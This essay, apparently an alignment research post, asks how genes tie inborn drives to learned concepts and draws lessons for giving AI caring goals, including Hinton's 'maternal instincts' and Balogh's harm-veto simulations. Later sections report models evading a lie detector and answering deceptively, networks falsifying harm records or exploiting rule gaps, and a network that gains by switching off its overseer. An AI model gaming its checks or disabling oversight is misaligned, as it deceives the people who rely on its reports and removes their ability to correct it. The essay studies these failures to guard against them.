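Cannell recognises that a learner trained by a poor detector may copy the detector's mistakes. He suggests that the brain also checks how well something fits the examples it learned from. A cat detector trained this way could reject a stuffed toy that triggered the crude detector. This check might stop a chick from following everything that moves, but it would not rule out the dog, which is as familiar and distinctive as the mother.

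The two also disagree about how many inborn cues there are. Byrnes expects a great many, while Cannell thinks curiosity and a general drive to keep one's options open explain most human motives, with sex as the main exception. Byrnes points out that parental care is another exception. Raising young takes time and food that a parent could use for other things, so a drive to keep options open would often work against parental care.

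### Kulveit: concepts form around signals from the body

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks the puzzle looks harder than it is because it starts with the cortex. Long before animals had a cortex, they had circuits that regulated feeding, mating and responses to danger. The cortex receives signals about the state of these circuits through interoception, the sense of the body's internal condition. It learns to predict these signals along with its other inputs, so its concepts are connected to the older circuits from the start. For example, the thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off a bodily fear response, and the brain plans to avoid the situation that would cause that response.

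Genes would set a goal by fixing what the brain expects of the body, such as not being hungry, and the brain would learn actions that make that expectation come true. Genes could then specify goals using more than raw sights and smells, because a bodily state such as hunger already summarises much processing.

The ewe's case supports part of this account. Stretching of the birth canal, a signal from inside her body, starts both her care and the period in which she learns her lamb's smell. But her body is in the same state whichever lamb is in front of her, so that state cannot determine which smell she learns. Something else has to connect the state to the lamb that was there at the time.

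Turner conceded that the original argument should have said more about these older circuits, but asked what evidence there is that they give genes access to abstract concepts. Kulveit's answer relies mainly on general principles and everyday experience of fear. Kulveit's account may also be hard to distinguish from Byrnes's. In both, the brain learns to predict an older circuit, but Byrnes proposes a separate predictor for each reaction, while Kulveit relies on the cortex's general tendency to predict.

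### Sutskever: a fixed place in the brain

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence, discussed the problem with Dwarkesh Patel in a podcast interview released on 25 November 2025 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He said it is easy to see how evolution could make people want food that smells good, because genes can connect smell sensors to dopamine neurons. It is harder to see, he said, how genes could make people care about their social standing, because no sensor detects it and working it out takes a large part of the brain.

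Sutskever then speculated that evolution could have attached a desire to a location in the cortex, which he compared to "GPS coordinates". He reasoned that neurons in the cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, so cells that do related work form regions, and these regions lie in roughly the same place in most people. This is the simplest of the five accounts because the connection would not need a teaching signal.

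Patel objected that in people born blind, other senses take over visual areas of the cortex, and he doubted that these people stop wanting others to like them. Sutskever agreed and gave what he considered a stronger objection, that some people lose half of their brain in childhood and still have all the usual regions in the remaining half. He concluded that the theory was wrong and said he knew of no good alternative.

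Adam Marblestone later gave Byrnes's theory as an answer in an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Marblestone said the brain can find the neurons that matter for friendship by finding those that help predict its inborn reactions to friendly behaviour. These neurons can be anywhere in the predictor's inputs, so it does not matter if they move.

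### Do the locations really move?

Sutskever cited no study for his point about losing a hemisphere, and the point is limited evidence because each hemisphere normally has its own version of many regions. A child who loses one hemisphere may therefore still have those regions in their usual places in the other. The point counts mainly against fixed locations for abilities that usually depend on one side, such as language.

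Turner also argued from blindness. People born blind develop very different functional areas, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it. Yet blind people care about others, so Turner concluded that no such circuit explains why they care.

At least one relevant area forms in about the same place even in people who have never seen. Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) scanned people born blind while they explored 3D-printed faces and other objects by touch. Part of the fusiform gyrus responded more to the faces than to the other objects, in the region where sighted people have a face-selective area. The researchers suggest that long-range connections with other parts of the brain determine where the area forms. Genes could influence those connections.

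This weakens Turner's argument from blindness but does little to support the fixed-location account. A drive connected to this region, like one connected to the simulated face area, would be aimed at faces in general, not at one child.

Evidence from chicks suggests a more modest role for location. A chick's memory for the object it follows depends on the IMM, which is in the same place in every chick and seems to be connected to approach behavior before learning. Genes may therefore specify where the memory is stored without specifying its content. Byrnes's predictors are similar in that each has a fixed output but learned inputs.

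### Is the cortex blank at the start?

Byrnes assumes that the cortex learns from scratch, starting with no useful content. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* lists the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among those who agree. The psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think that evolution built much more specific abilities into the mind. Some AI researchers take a view in between, comparing the newborn cortex to a network that evolution has already trained.

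Some evidence counts against a completely blank cortex. The auditory cortex of virgin mice already favours the typical rhythm of pup cries, though the mice may have heard such cries from littermates. Waves of activity in the retina could also begin to organise the visual cortex before the eyes open. Genes can more easily target a cortex that starts with some structure, at least for broad categories such as faces.

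This question matters less than the debate suggests, because even a richly structured cortex could not contain one particular lamb's smell in advance. Turner regards a blank cortex as sufficient for the argument but not necessary. A discussion under *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor* also covers a predictor that starts with useful inborn connections and improves with experience. Fruit flies may have something like this, because some output neurons in their learning centre receive signals that have not been randomly mixed.

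A neural circuit can change without learning. Pregnancy hormones remodel galanin neurons in the hypothalamus, and hormones can make a mouse respond more strongly to pups without teaching her anything about them. Byrnes argues that such changes fit his division between learning and hardwired parts, because a fixed program can also contain values that change, as a video game keeps track of a player's health.

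### Does the cue find a concept or reward an action?

In Turner's account, rewards could shape behaviour without any mechanism that searches for a concept. A mouse that enjoys touching a pup repeats whatever led to it, and her brain forms a concept of pups because the concept helps her get more contact. Byrnes and Cannell think the inborn cue also connects the drive to a learned pattern, so that the pattern itself can produce the reaction.

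The dopamine experiments fit the reward account well. Silencing the dopamine signal near pups made virgin mice slower to approach them later, and the signal began to appear in response to a door that predicted a pup.

Other results are harder to explain by rewarded actions alone, because the animals' behaviour changed without a rewarded action of the same kind. Some virgin mice learned to retrieve pups after only watching a mother do it, and chicks whose IMM had been electrically stimulated approached a flashing light they had never followed.

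These results suggest that an account based only on repeating successful actions is incomplete. They do not refute Turner, because a reward can also strengthen the value of a sight or a thought. The brain probably uses both rewards and a more direct connection. Rewards can improve the way a mouse reaches a pup, while the more direct connection lets a chick want something it has only seen.

### Does the inborn cue go on teaching?

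If an animal can learn from the cue throughout its life, it should keep updating its target whenever the cue appears with something new. This seems to happen with rewards, since a mother rat can learn to prefer a new place that she associates with cocaine. Coots learn to recognize their chicks anew each year, but reed warblers seem to rely more on what they learned in their early nests.

The ewe stops accepting other newborns once she has learned her own, which fits Cannell's account. But her readiness also fades if someone removes her lamb at birth, so the cue can lose its effect without a learned lamb to replace it. The change in her hormones and brain chemistry after birth may be enough to end this readiness.

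In chicks, the detector and the memory are at least partly separate, but this does not show whether a successful memory would eventually make the detector unnecessary.

Human parents continue to love children who no longer look like babies. This counts against any account in which the attachment always depends on the original features. But by then the child has provided many other rewards, including company and affection, so the parents' continued love does not show that the first cue has stopped driving learning.

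### Removing the cue after the bond has formed

A better test would remove the original cue before other rewards could take its place. Researchers could let chicks imprint on a moving object that provides no food or warmth, then silence the inborn detector and keep showing them the object. In a second group, they could activate the detector after the sensitive period while the chicks looked at something new.

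| Account | Silencing the detector after imprinting | Activating it later with a new object in view |
|---|---|---|
| Turner: continuing sensory reward | Attachment gradually weakens | Chicks begin to value the new object |
| Byrnes: predictor keeps learning | Attachment weakens if silence counts as an error | Chicks also become attached to the new object |
| Byrnes: predictor stops learning | Attachment lasts | Brief approach, but no new attachment |
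| Cannell: detector replaced | Attachment lasts | Little or no effect |
| Kulveit: prediction of bodily states | Attachment lasts if the object still calms the chick | New attachment only if the chick's bodily state changes too |
| Fixed location | Attachment lasts | No new attachment |

The predictions for Turner and Kulveit are the least certain, because neither account specifies how long a learned value lasts once its original support has gone. The experiment would need a control group of chicks that had a working detector and saw the object equally often, since chicks might lose interest in it anyway.

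If the attachment lasted, the chick's immediate response when the detector was activated would help separate the remaining accounts. On Cannell's account, activating the detector should do little in an older chick because the learned circuit has taken over. On Byrnes's account, it could still trigger approach directly, even after the predictor has stopped learning. To test the fixed-location account, researchers could instead find chicks whose memory had formed in a different place, perhaps after early brain damage, and see whether they still followed the object.

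The main practical obstacle is finding the detector. Experiments on inexperienced chicks point to parts of the amygdala and the lateral septum, while Byrnes's version relies on the optic tectum, the bird equivalent of the superior colliculus. Researchers would first have to show that silencing one of these areas before imprinting removes the inborn preference, and that silencing it later does not simply stop the chick from seeing or moving.

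## Giving AI systems goals defined on what they have learned

Suppose an engineer wants a household robot to keep people from harm. The simplest goal to program is one defined on a sensor, such as keeping the robot's microphone from picking up screams. The robot could achieve this by protecting people, or by soundproofing the bedroom. The engineer wants a goal defined on the robot's learned concept of a person being harmed, which is hard to specify for much the same reason that it is hard for genes to specify "my infant".

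*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) is an early description of this difficulty. People mostly value things they infer, such as a friend's happiness, and not the sights and sounds they infer them from, since a friend can smile without being happy. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from how they rank them. People rank a world low if its pictures include mass graves, but they can't mark it down for a massacre they don't see. The AI therefore learns to prefer massacres that the pictures miss to ones they show. Asking people to rank the AI's actions would not solve this, because they can't predict everything an action would lead to.

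A concept may also correspond to nothing in the world, as with ghosts. Wentworth thinks other concepts, such as "tree", do have counterparts, because they describe patterns that even an alien would find useful for prediction. Even if an AI has learned the right concept, the designer still has to connect a goal to it.

### Hinton's "maternal instincts"

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, suggested in August 2025 that AI should have "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He expects any capable AI agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining control, so he thinks people will not be able to keep it submissive. The only case he knows of something less intelligent controlling something more intelligent is "a mother being controlled by her baby". He adds that most caring AIs would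 not want to remove the instinct, because they would not want people to die.

Shibu (2025) reports in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’* that Hinton did not know how to build such a system but urged researchers to work on it. When an interviewer asked him in November 2025 whether that work had begun, Hinton answered "Not really" (Balogh, 2026, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*).

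The proposal had changed little by 2026. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our* reports that Hinton called it "the best I can do here, so far" in a Toronto talk that spring. According to one slide, AI should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". Hinton also argued that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that his call for maternal instincts, repeated at a summit in New York, set off a dispute among cognitive scientists. Hinton discussed the idea again in a Vienna lecture in October.

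Hinton's comparison with a mother describes the result he wants but offers little help in achieving it. A baby can influence its mother because her brain already responds to its cries and its face. In a talk quoted in *Beyond Doom with AI*, Hinton acknowledges that a mother's care comes from built-in instincts, hormones and social pressure. An AI's designer would have to supply all of these or find substitutes.

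Success might also mean that adults who depended on a far more intelligent AI never got to make their own decisions again. A mother often overrules her baby for its own good, but the baby eventually grows up.

### Does care need a body?

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal instincts in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. TechCentral.ie agrees and argues that people turn to biology because they have no satisfying engineering solution for controlling AI.

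The animal experiments partly support Thagard. Hormones prepare the care circuits of mice and sheep, and blocking these hormones at the right moment can prevent care. But virgin rats also come to care for pups through exposure alone, without pregnancy hormones. *The mind of a mother*, from the University of Toronto Mississauga, cites studies by Fleming and others which suggest that exposure to a baby can produce a similar compulsion to nurture in men and women.

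So behaviour seems to depend on how the circuits respond, and that response can be produced in more than one way. An artificial network might be able to undergo an equivalent change without hormones. This reply is weaker if caring requires feeling something, since no experiment on rats can show that a computer program could have feelings. But Hinton's purpose is to keep people safe, and for that the system's behaviour matters more than its feelings.

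Another reply accepts Thagard's conclusion but gives a different reason. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes its writers as saying that biochemistry is not the whole issue. They have argued that AI cannot have emotional intelligence, partly because its simulation of emotion is "strategic". This worry is more practical, because a system rewarded in training for sounding concerned may learn to do so whether or not it helps anyone.

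Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more favourable to Hinton's idea. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he called it a simplified version of "objective-driven AI", in which a system is built so that it can pursue only the goals people give it, within fixed guardrails. These would include empathy and subservience to humans, along with many simple rules such as not running people over. LeCun compared the guardrails to the instincts evolution built into animals.

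Some of these rules could work like inborn cue detectors. A robot can stop its arm whenever something warm comes close, without understanding what a person is. But empathy depends on a learned concept of what another person wants or feels, so calling it hardwired doesn't explain how to build it in. Even "don't run people over" requires a system to recognise people in wheelchairs, in costumes or under blankets.

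### A small world with a veto on harm

Balogh, who works on health data at Semmelweis University in Hungary, tried to make the proposal testable. Balogh argues that a machine has to be raised to care before it can act as a mother, so in Balogh's design a "mother" network trains a "child" network and is then removed.

The child network acts in a tiny simulated world. People sometimes become thirsty, and the network then has two steps to bring them water, which may be poisoned. It can give someone the water, swap it for clean water, or do a task of its own that earns a reward. A faster version of the task earns a larger reward but uses up the time left for helping.

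Three components determine what the network does:

1. A fixed vocabulary of harm grades whatever happens to a person. No harm counts as 1, failing to bring water in time as 0.2, and poisoning as 0. People write this vocabulary, and training cannot change it.
2. A learned measure of acceptability scores each action from 0 to 1. The score reflects the worst harm that could still follow if the network made the best possible choices afterwards.
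3. A veto blocks every action that scores below 0.5. If all of them do, it allows only those with the highest score. The network's own reward decides among the actions that remain.

The table shows the scores when someone is thirsty, the water is poisoned and two steps remain.

| Action | Grade of immediate result | Acceptability | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the water | 0 | 0 | No |
| Do the fast task | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
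| Do the ordinary task | 1 | 0.2 | No |
| Swap the water | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The ordinary task harms nobody immediately, but it leaves only one step, which is not enough to swap the water and then deliver it.

A penalty for harm would be simpler than a veto, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. In Balogh's world, the network receives a reward of 3 for helping. If the penalty for harm is *c*, the network chooses the harmful action when the reward for its own task exceeds 3 + *c*. Even a penalty of 1,000 fails if that reward exceeds 1,003. A penalty is enough only if the designer knows how large the other rewards can get. Care in animals is more like a penalty, because it competes with other drives, such as hunger, and can lose. The veto removes harmful actions before the network's other goals have any influence, so it does not compete with them.

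### What the construction achieved

A goal attached to a learned concept could become detached if the network's representation of that concept later changed. To test this, Balogh added a second small world, in which the network answers requests and must not say one harmful word to anyone. Balogh then trained the network further to make its internal activity for harmless and harmful speech more similar.

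After each proposed change, the program checked whether it could still read all the required judgements from the network's activity with a safety margin. If it could not, it tried a smaller change or rejected the change. In one of the three networks, it rejected 72 of 120 changes. Without this check, the networks at their worst misjudged 18, 6 and 4 types of situation.

The protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. These included 270 speech episodes, all of which the networks completed without a harmful word. In 54 of the remaining episodes, all involving water, some harm was unavoidable, and the networks chose the lesser harm. A comparison program with no veto caused avoidable harm from 144 of 162 starting situations.

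The test was smaller than it sounds. Its 486 episodes come from running three networks from the same 162 starting situations, and each episode lasted at most two actions. Still, the networks made the same choices as an exact calculation that used the complete rules of the world. This is good evidence that a judgement about harm can survive further learning when every change is checked.

Balogh supplied 27 types of situation by hand for the water world and 21 for the speech world. Each type specifies such things as whether someone needs help, how much time is left and whether the water is safe, so the networks never have to infer from a sentence or a picture that someone is thirsty. Balogh leaves that problem for later work. The construction therefore shows how to protect a link between a goal and a concept, but not how a system could find the concept.

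Even a small change to the world can make the list of situations inadequate. If two people are thirsty at once and two steps remain, the network has to start helping immediately, but the original description covers only one thirsty person. The measure then allows the network to do its ordinary task, and one person goes without water.

Balogh also tested the difference between a goal based on people's actual condition and one based on records of it. In one experiment, the child network gained a new action that falsified the record of what had happened to a person. A network that had learned from these records came to treat the new action as fully acceptable. That network caused harm at a rate of 0.264 per step, while the recorded rate was zero. A network that learned from people's actual condition kept harm to the unavoidable level of 0.012.

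The second network did well even when the new action removed a thirsty person from its view, because a request that disappears unserved counts as a failure in the vocabulary. But this result depends on the simulation reporting people's condition correctly at other times. Balogh acknowledges that the method would not protect people from a network that could fake the relief itself.

The construction also doesn't support Hinton's hope that a caring system would choose to stay that way. Balogh assumes that the veto and the rule for accepting changes are protected, and has no general result on whether the network would keep them given the choice. In a related simulation, the child network could switch off the mother network during training. It was better off doing so whenever the reward for helping was less than about 82% of the reward for its own task.

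### What a designer can do that genes cannot

Genes have to set up the link between a drive and a concept before the brain has learned anything. A designer can instead train a network first, find the concept, and then attach the goal. So Turner's point that an engineer cannot know in advance where a concept will form applies only to goals fixed before training. Even for those goals, the fnord experiment shows that a designer can sometimes specify a target by its relations to other things.

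Language models make the search easier because they have learned words for their concepts. A designer can collect passages in which someone is being harmed and similar passages in which nobody is, then record the model's internal activity as it processes each one. A small program called a probe is trained on these recordings to distinguish the two kinds of passage. The designer can test the probe on new passages and start again if it does badly, whereas genes have no mechanism for inspecting what a brain has learned.

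Evolution has some advantages over a designer. Natural selection has tested parental drives over a vast number of generations by whether the young survived, while a designer can test a probe only on examples that somebody thought to collect. An inborn drive also influences an animal's learning from the start, whereas a goal added later may have to overcome tendencies the network has already acquired.

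### Rewards read from inside a network

Researchers have started to use probes in training. *Features as Rewards*, published in February 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes to find claims that a language model was probably making up. The model was a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Training rewarded it for correcting these claims, and probes scored the corrections. The trained model was 58% less likely to make things up than the original and did about as well on standard tests. The researchers ran the probes on an unchanged copy of the model, so training could not directly alter the activity the probes read.

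This is close to what the robot's engineer wants, because the reward depends on something the model has learned to represent rather than on a simple feature of the text. But false claims are an unusually convenient target, because researchers can look up many of the facts and find out when a probe is wrong. They have no comparable way to check whether a person's life is going well.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, 2025) reported more mixed results. The researchers used a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity to help decide which answers training should favour. Under some conditions, the model learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough of the lies, or when the researchers limited how far training could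 move the model from its starting point. Training a system to score well on a reading of its internal activity can make that reading less accurate.

In an update by Jack Lindsey on 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that the company already runs monitors in production based on tools that translate a language model's internal activity into text. But the team said the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A reward has to meet a stricter standard than a monitor, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well, including behaviour that the tool scores highly by mistake.

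### Where would the first proxy come from?

Cannell hopes to give AI a concern for people the way he thinks brains acquire their drives, by using a simple proxy to pick out the right learned concept. He would first develop the system in a simulation, where a program can look up the true state of every character, and then retrain it in the real world. Byrnes asked how anyone would calculate the proxy there, and whether someone could write the code today, walk around town with it and see what it produced in different situations. He argued that until there is an answer, it hardly matters whether the proxy should stand for people's happiness or for their power to shape their own future.

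Cannell suggested two possibilities. One is to copy the brain's empathy system, which he thinks relies on inborn signals and detectors for cues such as facial expression, gaze, tone of voice and blinking. The other is to use interpretability tools to find where a trained AI represents other people and their values, then use that part of the network as the proxy for training the next AI.

The first suggestion depends on biology that nobody has fully worked out, so engineers have no complete design to copy. Software can classify facial expressions, but a capable system could make people smile without making their lives better.

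The second suggestion looks more practical, since language models already have detailed concepts of people. Someone could connect a video model to a camera, carry it around town and record how strongly a probe for "person in distress" responds, so Byrnes's question has at least a partial answer. But this would test the proxy only in ordinary situations, and its errors would matter most in situations nobody has seen before, which a powerful AI could create. The next AI might also learn those errors with the concept, just as a predictor in the brain can copy the mistakes of the detector that trains it.

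### What could go wrong, judging by animals

A broad cue can work well because of the setting in which it is used. Mother rats are attracted to pups in general, but Emotion Researcher's *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love* notes that in nature they also learn where their nest is. The pups they find there are their own. Training data could make a broad cue work well for an AI in the same way. If nearly all the distress in the data comes from real people, a probe that responds to any display of distress will look accurate. Once in use, the system would also encounter actors, fictional characters and other AIs that imitate distress.

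LeCun notes that parental instincts spill over to other species, so that people and many other animals protect helpless or cute creatures, including species they might otherwise eat. People find lambs adorable and also eat them, so a drive that reaches another species by accident gives it little protection. This spillover is therefore weak encouragement for people who hope to be looked after by a different kind of mind.

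Early examples can also do lasting damage. If a bird learned to recognise its young from a first brood that held only a cuckoo, it would reject its own chicks from then on. Balogh encountered a milder version of this problem when a network that had learned to care for people named Anna and Béla failed a newcomer named Cili in a quarter to a third of cases. Describing people by their situation instead of their name solved this, and a measure trained with two people then worked for 128.

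Balogh also gave the mother network a faulty rule, too cautious in one respect and incomplete in another, to test whether the child network could recover from bad teaching.

- A child network whose measure could not change kept both faults.
- One whose measure went on learning from what happened to people corrected both.
- One whose measure also learned from its own reward corrected the excessive caution, but in four of five runs it exploited the gap in the rule.

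It would seem best, then, to let a system go on learning what harms people, but only from what happens to them. Some bad teaching is tolerable. Suppose a fraction *f* of the teaching comes from a source that always says everything is fine. The learned score for leaving someone thirsty then settles at

0.2 × (1 − *f*) + 1 × *f*

This reaches the veto's threshold of 0.5 when *f* is 0.375, so the measure permits neglect once more than about three-eighths of the teaching is bad. Protecting the measure from all change would avoid this risk but would also preserve any mistakes already in it. Balogh leaves open whether a single learning rule could both correct mistakes and guarantee that good judgements survive.

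An AI's drive to care for people would end too soon if it copied the typical mammalian parental drive, which depends on the animal's state. A ewe that loses her lamb soon stops being ready to mother one, and male mice go back to killing pups once their own have grown up. These changes do little harm when the young have died or no longer need care, but people would not outgrow their dependence on a much more intelligent AI.

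Hinton's argument that caring AIs would not want to remove their own instinct does not address how an instinct could be lost without a decision to remove it. A male mouse stops caring for pups because his brain changes and he no longer wants to. The nearest equivalent in an AI might be concern for people that appears only in conditions similar to those of its training. Engineers can test for this by varying the conditions, but they cannot try every situation the system will meet.

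Human parents offer a more hopeful model, because their attachment usually lasts after the child has lost its baby face and left home. But parents are attached to particular children, whereas an AI that served everyone would have to care about billions of people, most of whom it would know little about. Devotion to one individual can also come with hostility to others, as when a ewe butts away a strange lamb. An AI devoted to one user or one country could be dangerous to everybody else. The mouse that fetches any pup is a better model in this respect, although a designer would want the AI to have a much better concept of a person than a mouse needs of a pup.
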